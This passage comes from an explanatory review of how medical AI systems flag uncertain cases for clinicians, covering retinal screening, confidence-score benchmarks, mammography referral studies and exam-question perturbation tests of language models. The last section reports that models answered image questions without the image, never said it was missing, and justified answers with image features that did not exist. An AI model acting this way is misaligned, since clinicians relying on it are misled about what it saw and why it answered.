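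Newer foundation models have not removed the problem. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, added a small classifier to RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images. On 366 images from the Indian collection used in training, the classifier missed three diseased eyes, and referring the most uncertain 20% of images caught all three. On 1,878 images from another collection, it missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes. Referring the most uncertain 20%, measured by entropy, caught 97 of those, fewer than the 123 expected from referring 20% at random. A classifier trained on the second collection did better, and referral cut its missed cases from 129 to 72.

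Mardhani also checked whether lowering the threshold for calling an eye diseased could replace referral. On the 366 images, a threshold low enough to catch every diseased eye produced 67 false alarms. Referral left 14 false alarms and gave a clinician 73 photographs to read. Referral hardly reduced the number of patients who would need a clinician's attention, which was 216 compared with 221 under the lower threshold, counting every eye the model called diseased or referred. Its advantage is that a clinician reads the doubtful photographs before anyone tells those patients they may have the disease. On the second collection, the classifier trained there had to call 979 of 1,034 healthy eyes diseased to avoid missing any diseased ones.

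A model can refer more cases at a new site and still refer too few to maintain its accuracy. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a confidence cut-off chosen for 95% accuracy kept 88% of images from the original source and referred the rest. Accuracy on the kept images was 94.7%. On two outside collections, the same cut-off kept 67% and 59% of images, but accuracy on those was only 85.0% and 66.5%.

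The largest recent comparison supports the benchmark's finding that no method is best everywhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested six approaches on more than 242,000 retinal photographs covering three diseases. Test-time augmentation, one of the six, measures how much predictions vary over 20 altered copies of an image. For age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, it let one model keep 57.3% of cases, rather than refer them, at a 5% error rate, compared with 4.7% using the model's plain confidence score. For diabetic retinopathy, it worsened the ranking of errors, and no method let a model keep more than 6.0% of cases at that error rate.

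That 6.0% is much less encouraging than the RETINA result on US images, where the deep ensemble had an error rate below 3% on the half of cases it kept. The newer models were worse at ranking patients to begin with, with AUCs of about 0.8. The researchers trained only the models' final layers, and the members of each ensemble differed only in that layer. Disagreement between members was worse than the plain confidence score at ranking errors in all nine combinations of disease and model. But networks that share nearly all their weights tend to make similar predictions, so this result does not rule out ensembles of separately trained networks.

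Conformal prediction was more consistent. Its prediction sets contained the true answer 86% to 95% of the time, against a target of 90%. Jebeli and colleagues set the cut-offs on images from the same pool as the test images, which avoids the change of hospital that invalidated the guarantee for prostate biopsies. They did not systematically measure the sets' sizes, so it is unclear how many patients would still need a clinician.

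Some newer benchmarks don't test referral. *FOCUS* (2026), for example, tests retinal models under dataset shift and reports AUC and expected calibration error (ECE). In the RETINA results for India, Monte Carlo dropout did better than mean-field variational inference on both measures (AUC of 0.94 against 0.91, ECE of 0.09 against 0.13), but it was worse at choosing which images to refer. The half it referred contained 55% of its errors, compared with 75% for the mean-field method.

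## Silent failures: comparing confidence scores when the data change

No uncertainty method was consistently best on retinal scans. Researchers have proposed many other confidence scores, including some built to catch a classifier's errors, and most need extra training or computing time. The probability a network gives to its top answer is also a confidence score, and it needs neither. Three linked benchmarks from 2022 and 2023 tested whether the purpose-built scores catch more errors than this probability does.

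Researchers call it the maximum softmax score. The last layer of a network gives each possible answer k a raw score zₖ, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three diagnoses become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the maximum softmax score is 0.67.

### Nine scores on familiar images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six collections of medical images, including chest radiographs, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. They focused on images that resemble the training data rather than on distribution shifts, because most images a hospital's classifier receives should be of this kind, and it will still get some of them wrong.

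The alternatives included Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. Others use the network's internal representation of an image. TrustScore, for example, compares the image's distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest one of any other class. ConfidNet is a second network trained to predict the probability that the first one gave to the true answer.

None of the alternatives consistently beat the maximum softmax score at separating right answers from wrong ones, and this was also true for two further network designs. TrustScore did well on some datasets but poorly on pneumonia and kidney cells, where the network's internal representations of the classes overlapped more. The maximum softmax score was still not very good. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most of them a threshold that accepted 80% of the right answers also accepted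 a large share of the errors.

These results also cast doubt on some earlier successes of Monte Carlo dropout. Bernhardt and colleagues trained every classifier in their main comparison with dropout and left it on during testing only for the dropout scores. They point out that other studies, including the retinal benchmark by Band and colleagues, used a plain network trained without dropout. Some of Monte Carlo dropout's advantage in those studies may therefore come from training with dropout rather than from a better measure of uncertainty.

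### Why calibration does not help to find errors

Model A in the earlier three-model example was perfectly calibrated, but its confidence didn't help find errors. A simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues shows that a badly calibrated model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones as well as a calibrated model's. Two models give the same 10,000 answers, about half of them right. The first model's confidence is the true chance p that each answer is right, which ranges from 0 to 1. The second model's confidence is 0.9 + 0.1p, so it is never below 0.9. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02 for the calibrated model and 0.45 for the overconfident one, but the AUROC of confidence is 0.82 for both because the order of the cases is the same. Referring every case below 0.95 on the overconfident model therefore selects the same cases as referring every case below 0.5 on the calibrated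 one.

This is what Bungert and colleagues mean when they call calibration "orthogonal" to preventing silent failures. Jaeger and colleagues add that, in practice, a hospital that wants to refer 20% of cases, or to keep errors below 5%, can find the threshold on held-out cases without calibrating the scores. Calibration matters when a clinician has to read the score as a probability.

### The area under the risk–coverage curve

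Bernhardt and colleagues judged each score separately from the classifier's accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues object that some scoring methods change how the classifier is trained, and so change which errors it makes. On two standard sets of small everyday photographs, ConfidNet separated right answers from wrong ones better than dropout-averaged softmax did. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout system left fewer silent failures overall.

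This is why they prefer the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. To calculate it, rank the cases by confidence, find the error rate among the most confident one, two, three and so on, and average the results. Suppose a classifier answers five cases and gets only its most confident and least confident answers wrong:

AURC = (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5 ≈ 0.50

Lower is better, and a score that ranked cases at random would average 0.40, the overall error rate. (Some software joins the points with straight lines, which changes the result for five cases but hardly matters for thousands.)

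Bernhardt and colleagues had avoided risk–coverage curves for the opposite reason. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its curve can be lower even if its confidence scores are no better at identifying errors. The choice of measure depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between complete systems needs to know how many errors remain after the least confident cases are set aside, whereas a developer adding a confidence score to a finished classifier needs to know how well the score ranks correct predictions above errors.

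Jaeger and colleagues tested a dozen confidence scores on six image collections, one of them medical (lymph-node slides), and found that none of the alternatives beat softmax across a realistic range of shifts. With an ordinary convolutional network, softmax's AURC rose from 1.0% on familiar slides to 14.3% on slides from a new hospital. ConfidNet did slightly better on both, with 0.5% and 13.2%, but its AURC on photographs from wildlife cameras was more than twice that of softmax.

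They also found that rounding can put the softmax baseline at a disadvantage. If software stores the numbers with too few digits, very high probabilities round to exactly 100% and can no longer be ranked, so a new score could appear to beat softmax for this reason alone. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, 16-bit numbers cut the AUROC of confidence on lymph-node slides from 0.96 to 0.89. On one set of everyday photographs, even the standard 32-bit format cut it from 0.95 to 0.86.

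### Four medical tasks under changed conditions

Bungert and colleagues brought the same method to medicine in 2023, with four tasks:

- **Chest radiographs.** They pooled three public collections and held out one at a time as the new site.
- **Skin lesions.** The classifier labels dermatoscope images benign or malignant. The new sites were a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Barcelona, and the unseen lesion types were keratoses.
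- **Cells under a fluorescence microscope.** The images came from 51 batches, ten of which the researchers held out.
- **Lung nodules on CT.** They held out nodules with spiky edges or a low texture rating.

They also altered the images in all four tasks with brightness changes, motion blur, distortion and noise. The table gives the AURC of the maximum softmax score.

| Task | No shift | Altered images | New site or batch | Unseen type |
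|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | – | 12.1% |

The skin classifier performed well on images from new hospitals and on altered images, but failed almost completely on unseen lesion types. Its AURC of 49.3% on these is about what a coin toss would score on a two-way choice. A developer who had tested it only at other hospitals would not have found this failure.

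None of the eight alternatives reliably beat the baseline. Averaging softmax over Monte Carlo dropout runs worked best overall, but it lowered the AURC by about one percentage point at most, made no difference on skin lesions and did slightly worse on altered microscope images. By comparison, moving the chest radiograph classifier to a new site raised the AURC by almost eight points.

Another method combines dropout with Deep Gamblers, a training technique that lets a network assign some probability to giving no answer. It would have looked best in an ordinary test, because it had the lowest AURC on three of the four tasks when the data had not changed, including 4.0% on lung nodules. But on altered nodule images its AURC was 9.0%, worse than the baseline's 8.2%. The score that did best on skin images from New York did poorly on those from Barcelona, so success at one new site did not guarantee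 success at another.

Bungert and colleagues examined the failures. Some malignant lesions from New York were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training images, and so resembled the benign ones. Benign lesions of types not seen in training had the rough skin and irregular shapes of the cancers the classifier had learned from. In both cases the image contained features that the network had learned to associate with the wrong class, which would explain why it was confident.

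### The case against AURC

Three of the researchers who had recommended AURC later helped write a critique of it. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives far too much weight to a few very confident errors. In the five-case example, the most confident error contributes 0.46 to the AURC and the least confident error contributes 0.04.

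Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of errors among cases that weren't referred by the total number of cases, including the referred ones, before averaging. It estimates how often a patient who comes to the clinic would receive a wrong answer that nobody checks. The example below compares two confidence scores for a classifier that gets two of five cases wrong.

| Measure | Errors ranked 1st and 5th by confidence | Errors ranked 2nd and 3rd |
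|---|---|---|
| AUROC of confidence (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.28 |

AURC favours the score that is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, simply because its top case happens to be right. AUGRC favours the better one. On a large test set, with accuracy a, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

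so it always improves when either accuracy or the ranking improves. For two models that are both 90% accurate, one with an AUROC of 0.86 and one with uninformative confidence, it is 0.018 and 0.050.

The choice of measure affects published rankings. When Traub and colleagues re-evaluated 13 confidence scores from the earlier benchmark, the top three changed on five of six datasets. In one comparison on everyday photographs, AURC gave a better score to the system with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking, because the other system made a handful of confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images. That is a concern in medicine, where experts often disagree about the correct label.

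### When the output is an outline

Segmentation models can fail silently too. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested ways of finding bad outlines on CT and MRI scans of the brain, heart, prostate, lungs and kidneys. Most of the test sets included a shift, such as a new hospital or make of scanner. They measured quality by the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 for one that misses entirely:

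Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of one outline + area of the other)

The simple baseline, which is the usual shortcut of averaging a segmentation network's confidence over all the pixels in a scan, did worse here. Uncertain pixels cluster along the edge of a structure, so a large organ can get a low score even when the outline is good. The average was clearly better than a random ranking only for the heart and prostate.

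The best method overall was to train five networks, calculate the Dice score for each of the ten pairs of outlines they produce, and use the average as the confidence. For kidney tumours and COVID-19 lesions, this improved the AURC (with risk defined as one minus the Dice score) by more than 0.1 over the simple baseline. Comparing outlines from repeated dropout runs was a close second and needs only one trained network.

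Networks can agree on a wrong outline. On one kidney scan, all five networks outlined masses outside the kidneys, so their agreement was high and the failure was silent. Measuring how unusual a scan is compared with the training scans did not solve the problem. On most datasets, this method was the best at detecting scans from a different source, but not at finding bad outlines, because the networks segmented some unfamiliar scans well.

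Zenk and colleagues preferred AURC to a curve much like the one behind AUGRC. They said AURC was better established and that confident errors have relatively little effect on the other curve.

A hospital that buys a finished product may have no access to its internal workings and no second network to compare it with. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) propose two scores for checking such a product without either. For one score, they overlay the product's outline on the scan, pass the combined image through a general-purpose foundation model, and measure the result's distance from a set of correctly labelled examples. They evaluated both scores on prostate and hippocampus MRI within each site, so that a score could not perform well just by detecting which site a scan came from.

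### Newer scores and foundation models

Recent work on classification has mostly confirmed that the softmax baseline is strong. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks and compared the disagreement between them with uncertainty based on the top probability. The top probability ranked errors better by both AURC and AUGRC.

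Their system also shows what can happen at a new site. On images from a second collection, with all settings unchanged, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79 and the ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.19. The system did refer more images to a radiologist as its performance fell, but the share rose from 31% to 84%, which left radiologists with most of the work.

The strongest challenge to the baseline comes from a study of everyday photographs. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) point out that softmax reduces hundreds of numbers describing an image to a single confidence, so two images can have the same confidence even if one looks unlike anything in its predicted class. Their score, CANARY, combines the maximum softmax score with the image's distance from correctly classified training images of its predicted class.

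CANARY matched or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests across five networks and many kinds of shift. The gains were larger where softmax was weaker. For two versions of the same network, the AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points in the version with weaker softmax performance and by 0.08 in the other. Shin and Kim found larger gains on photographs with natural changes, but they did not test medical images.

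Foundation models have so far done more to reduce errors than to flag the ones that remain. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, a vision transformer with broad prior training had a lower AURC than the older networks on most datasets because it was more accurate, but its confidence scores were no better at separating errors from correct predictions. On lymph-node slides from the new hospital, the transformer's AURC was 6.3%, less than half that of the older network. A version with Monte Carlo dropout had an AURC of 30.4%, so adding dropout is not always safe.

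Results from newer medical models are similarly mixed. *Med-AR* (2026) presents two chest radiograph models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. In one evaluation, both ranked their errors better than an earlier type of model did, and the smaller model ranked them best, although the larger had better discrimination. But on the researchers' internal benchmark, both ranked their errors worse than the earlier model did. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* reports that medical pretraining usually improved calibration, and that recalibrating the other models did not consistently close the gap. It did not test how well the models ranked their errors.

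## Mammography: letting AI decide alone only when it is certain

A confidence score reduces a hospital's workload only when someone uses it to set a rule for which cases the AI decides alone and which go to a clinician. Researchers in breast cancer screening have tested several such rules on large numbers of past mammograms, and they have tested one of them on women attending routine screening in Spain.

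### Why screening suits referral

A screening programme invites healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every one to three years. It either tells a woman that her result is normal or recalls her for more tests. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a further opinion can settle disagreements. The second reader makes a difference, since 23% of the cancers that screening found in Norway were flagged by only one of the two radiologists, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*.

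Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, nearly all of it spent on normal mammograms, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* notes that false alarms can leave women anxious about breast cancer for up to three years and make them less likely to return for their next screening.

Referring uncertain cases to radiologists is easier in breast screening than in most of medicine. The decision is simply whether to recall a woman for more tests, and any mammogram the AI does not settle gets the double reading that programmes already use. Programmes also keep old mammograms along with the radiologists' decisions and the women's later diagnoses, so researchers can test a referral rule on past cases. They judge the rule mainly by the recall rate and the detection rate, which is the number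 of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.

The German company Vara tested an early rule of this kind on past mammograms. Its AI cleared those it was confident enough were normal and referred the rest to radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3% for the AI alone, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. Combining the two can improve on both when they make different mistakes, and here the combination reached a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.4%.

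### CoDoC: learning where clinicians do better

The referral estimates for retinal scans assumed that clinicians read every referred case correctly. Radiologists also make mistakes, so a mammogram that is hard for the AI is worth referring only if radiologists would do better on it. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, uses past cases to learn when clinicians would do better than the AI. For each of these cases, it needs the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). CoDoC does not need the images or access to the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could add it to an AI product it has bought.

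CoDoC looks for the ranges of scores in which referral improves a weighted combination of sensitivity and specificity. Below the AI's threshold, where the AI would clear the patient, the calculation for one range of scores is:

Gain from referral = λ × (rise in sensitivity) − (1 − λ) × (fall in specificity)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. Suppose the past cases include 400 women with cancer and 25,000 without. One range of scores just below the threshold contains ten of the women with cancer and 500 of the healthy women, and radiologists had recalled seven of the ten and 25 of the 500. Referring this range to radiologists would raise sensitivity by 7/400, or 1.75 percentage points, and lower specificity by 25/25,000, or 0.1 points. CoDoC would refer it if the two measures had equal weight, but would leave it to the AI if specificity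 had 19 times the weight of sensitivity. Above the threshold, referral can instead prevent false alarms at the risk of missing cancers.

When the past cases include few cancers, many different score ranges give the same result on those cases but different results on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the scores before comparing the AI with the clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) found that smoothing made almost no difference on large datasets but helped on a US dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

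The main test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Compared with double reading, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% at the same detection rate. It also cut clinicians' work by 66%, from 2.1 readings per mammogram to 0.7. However, the specificities in the preprint's results, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% with CoDoC, imply a smaller cut in false positives of about a fifth.

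The team also tested CoDoC on data from a US screening centre whose patients were not in the AI's training data. The AI did worse there on its own. The researchers set CoDoC's ranges using 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer. The combined system then found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than the centre's radiologists at a similar specificity, and the radiologists had to read fewer than half of the mammograms. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 13.2 points, so the gain could be small. In the retinal benchmark, by contrast, referral worked poorly on Indian scans when developers had used no Indian images to set it up.

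Referring cases to radiologists helps little when the AI is much better than they are, and more data would not change this. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial products that read chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis, using images from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three products, but gave no significant improvement for the other two, which were much better than the radiologists. The researchers then let the rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test cases. This is not a fair test, but it shows the best result any rule based on the score could achieve. The rule was still hardly better than the AI alone, because there was almost no range of scores in which referring the case to a radiologist would have helped.

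All of this was a replay of old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical".

### The Dutch study: referring by uncertainty

Sarah Verboom and her colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands based their rule on the AI's uncertainty. Their study, published in August 2025, used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women from the national screening programme in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. Radiologists had found 332 cancers at screening. Another 34 were interval cancers, diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round.

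The AI marks suspicious regions on a mammogram, estimates how likely each is to be malignant, and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* describes eight candidate measures of uncertainty, calculated either for the most suspicious region or for all regions. Some are based on Monte Carlo dropout and others on the estimated probability of malignancy.

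The rule has two thresholds. If uncertainty is above the first, two radiologists read the examination whatever its score. If not, the AI decides alone, recalling women whose score is above the second threshold and clearing the rest. The team used data from half of the women to choose the thresholds that most reduced radiologists' work without lowering detection or raising recall compared with double reading. They then tested the rule on the other half.

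The best measure of uncertainty was entropy, calculated from the average probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when that probability is 50%. The more elaborate measures did no better, which is consistent with the strong results of the plain softmax score in other medical tasks.

| Reading strategy | Examinations radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
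|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| AI clears only the lowest scores | 91.1% | similar | similar |
| AI decides everything | 0% | 52.8 | similar |

The AI decided 38% of examinations on its own, with almost no change in recalls or cancer detection. Letting it decide every examination would have more than doubled recalls while detecting the same number of cancers.

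The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. Some of that difference comes from the method itself, because removing the middling probabilities leaves scores near the two extremes, which are easier to rank correctly. A comparison with radiologists on the same examinations is better evidence. At the radiologists' specificity, the AI found 85.4% of the cancers in the certain group and double reading found 88.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the uncertain group, the AI found fewer cancers than the radiologists.

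Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. Dense tissue appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. Radiologists who read only the referred mammograms would therefore have a harder set than they read now, so reading 38% fewer examinations may save them less than 38% of their time. The researchers did not measure reading time.

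The rule would have missed one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI gave her examination a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. One of the two radiologists had also called the examination normal, and she was recalled only after arbitration. The AI alone would also have cleared two women with invasive cancer, whose scores were 40 and 44. The AI's uncertainties for them were 0.86 and 0.98, so the rule would have sent them to radiologists.

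AI alone would have decided 19% of the recalls, or between four and five for every 1,000 women screened. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could review the AI's recalls as well as its uncertain cases. That would add less than half a percentage point to the share of examinations they read. It might also lose some of the cancers that the AI found and radiologists had missed.

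### Low risk and high certainty are different rules

The Spanish study, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in March 2026, used a simpler rule. Transpara, a commercial AI product, sorted examinations by risk. Low-risk examinations counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The rule did not depend on how certain the AI was.

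| AI result | Spanish rule | Dutch rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, certain | AI clears | AI clears |
| Low score, uncertain | AI clears | Two radiologists read |
| High score, certain | Two radiologists read | AI recalls |
| High score, uncertain | Two radiologists read | Two radiologists read |

Cancer was slightly more common among the Dutch examinations the AI was certain about (9.8 per 1,000) than among the rest (8.6), because the certain group included obvious tumours as well as clearly normal breasts. The cut-off for "low risk" can also be based on workload more than safety. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes a simulation with a cut-off chosen in advance to exclude about half of all examinations.

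In the Dutch data, a rule that cleared only the examinations with the lowest scores could spare radiologists just 9% of examinations. This comparison probably makes the certainty rule look better than it is. A rule that only clears women cannot find extra cancers to make up for those it misses, so a single cancer with a low score limits how many examinations it can clear. The certainty rule also lets the AI recall women, and any extra cancers found that way can offset the missed ones.

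In the Spanish study, researchers collected results prospectively, as 31,301 women came for screening between 2022 and 2024. Every examination went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the AI strategy cut radiologists' reading by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women screened, and recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy.

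The extra cancers and extra recalls came from the third of examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help, since nobody read the others. The study therefore tested two changes at once, and the rise in detection is not evidence that clearing examinations unread is safe. The results also differed by type of scan. With tomosynthesis, which images the breast from several angles, neither detection nor recall changed significantly, while the reading workload fell by 65.5%.

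Cancers that double reading found but the AI strategy missed are more informative about safety. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports 11 such cancers and 54 that standard reading missed. In ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, which suggests these cancers were subtle. The difference between 54 and 11 is 43, but the detection rates imply about 31 extra cancers, so the two counts may not cover the same cases. ScreenPoint Medical makes Transpara and acknowledges that neither the product's US clearance nor its European certificate covers use without a radiologist.

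### Checking the mammograms nobody reads

Cancer is so rare in screening that high accuracy on the cleared mammograms is weak evidence that an AI works well. If an AI cleared two-thirds of all mammograms at random, more than 99% of those cleared would still be normal. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer system that reports its uncertainty. Its sensitivity was 93%, and its negative predictive value, the share of women it called negative who had no cancer, was 94.6%. That negative predictive value would be poor in ordinary screening, but the test set must have contained far more cancer than is found there, so the figure does not apply to screening programmes.

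A more useful number is the highest cancer rate among the cleared mammograms that the evidence still allows. If a programme checks n cleared mammograms and finds no cancer, the upper limit at 99% confidence is

1 − 0.01^(1/n).

For 1,000 mammograms, this is 4.6 per 1,000, not far below the 6.3 per 1,000 that double reading found among all the Spanish women. Showing that the rate is below one in 2,000 would take about 9,200 cleared mammograms with no cancers.

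Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, apply a limit of this kind to a low-risk rule. They also train the model to keep cancers away from the cut-off, which they recalculate throughout training. On mammograms from a US and Australian collection, this raised the share the AI could clear from 7.0% to 14.3% while still catching 98% of cancers. A model trained on that collection could clear 13.0% of cases from Newfoundland with the same 98% target, and 19.9% with a 95% target. These shares are far below the Spanish study's 64%, though the AI systems and the patients were different.

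Any of these rules can also become less reliable when a programme's equipment or patients change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI ran at 12 English screening sites without affecting care, and that its threshold had to change because of a distribution shift. The Dutch thresholds come from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Elías-Cabot and colleagues told Radiology Business, in *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, that programmes would need automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before leaving examinations unread.

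### What happened to women in a randomized trial

Interval cancers are a better guide than detection rates to whether screening missed fewer dangerous cancers, because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding more tumours that would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading.

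There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the upper end of the ratio's confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below that limit. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless quotes a radiologist who treats the 12% difference as a real improvement. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

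The AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself in this trial. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The saving therefore came from dropping the second reader. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings, and the outcome depended partly on how they used them. The trial sorted women by risk and did not test a rule based on certainty. Verboom's team is planning a prospective study of its certainty-based rule.

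## Medical exam questions: what happens when the question is altered

The AI systems in breast screening answer one question about one kind of image, whereas large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, accept any question in ordinary words, often with an image attached. Researchers have tested them on medicine mostly with exam questions written for doctors, and the scores are now close to perfect. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 95.6% right on MedQA, a bank of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic the Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in four health professions. The best score was 94.8%.

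*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* points out that scores this high leave little room to distinguish the leading models or to judge how well they would cope with unfamiliar cases. The scores also don't show whether a model worked out the diagnosis from the symptoms or used a shortcut, such as remembering the question from its training data or noticing that one option stands out. An exam gives both the same mark, but a shortcut doesn't help with a real patient. Researchers try to detect shortcuts with perturbation tests, which alter the question in ways that should defeat a shortcut but leave the medicine unchanged.

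### Removing the image

Microsoft researchers reported a series of these tests in a September 2025 preprint, and Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026. Many of the tests use quiz questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA, which pair an image with a written question and a list of possible answers. The table shows the preprint's results for GPT-5, one of the two most accurate models on the NEJM questions.

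| Change to the question | What the change isolates | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image (743 NEJM questions) | How far the text alone leads to the answer | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image (175 NEJM questions that need it) | Right answers that owe nothing to the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Reorder the options, with no image | Reliance on the answer's position | 37.7% | 32.0% |
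| Replace all four wrong options, with no image | Reliance on clues in the options | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Swap the image so that another option is right | Whether the answer follows the image | 83.3% | 51.7% |

A high score without the image is not always a fault, because a case history can point to a diagnosis and a doctor would draw the same inference from it. On the JAMA questions, GPT-5 lost less than four points when the image was removed, and clinicians who reviewed the benchmark judged that most of those questions could be solved from the text.

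The 175 questions are a stricter test because the researchers hand-picked them as requiring the image. With five options, random guessing would get 35 right. GPT-5 got 66 right without seeing any images, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about as well. Some of these questions contain no patient details, only "What is the diagnosis?" and five diseases. The answer to one is dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles. Without the image, GPT-5 chose dermatomyositis both before and after the researchers shuffled the options, and it did not mention that the image was missing.

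This could happen in a clinic if a photograph failed to upload. The doctor would get a diagnosis from a model that never received the picture, and might not be able to tell from the explanation that it was missing. The Microsoft researchers found model explanations that justified right answers with features that did not exist in the image.

### Changing the options

If a model has learned that the answer to a familiar question is B, it should do worse when the answer is moved to E. When the options were reordered on the questions without images, GPT-5 lost ten of its 66 right answers and o3 lost eleven. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because changes of about this size seem to occur anyway. Reordering should make no difference when the image is present, yet GPT-5 then gained eight right answers and the smaller o4-mini lost six.

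Replacing the wrong options gave a much clearer result. The researchers kept the right answer and replaced one, two, three and finally all four wrong options with plausible alternatives. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell at every step, from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini also ended at 17% to 20%, no better than guessing.

This result makes it less likely that the models reached the right answers by legitimate inference. A model that sensibly favoured common diseases should have kept some of its advantage, unless the replacements happened to be even more common. The advantage apparently came from the original set of options. The test cannot distinguish between models remembering the published question and models picking up clues from how its writers chose the wrong answers.

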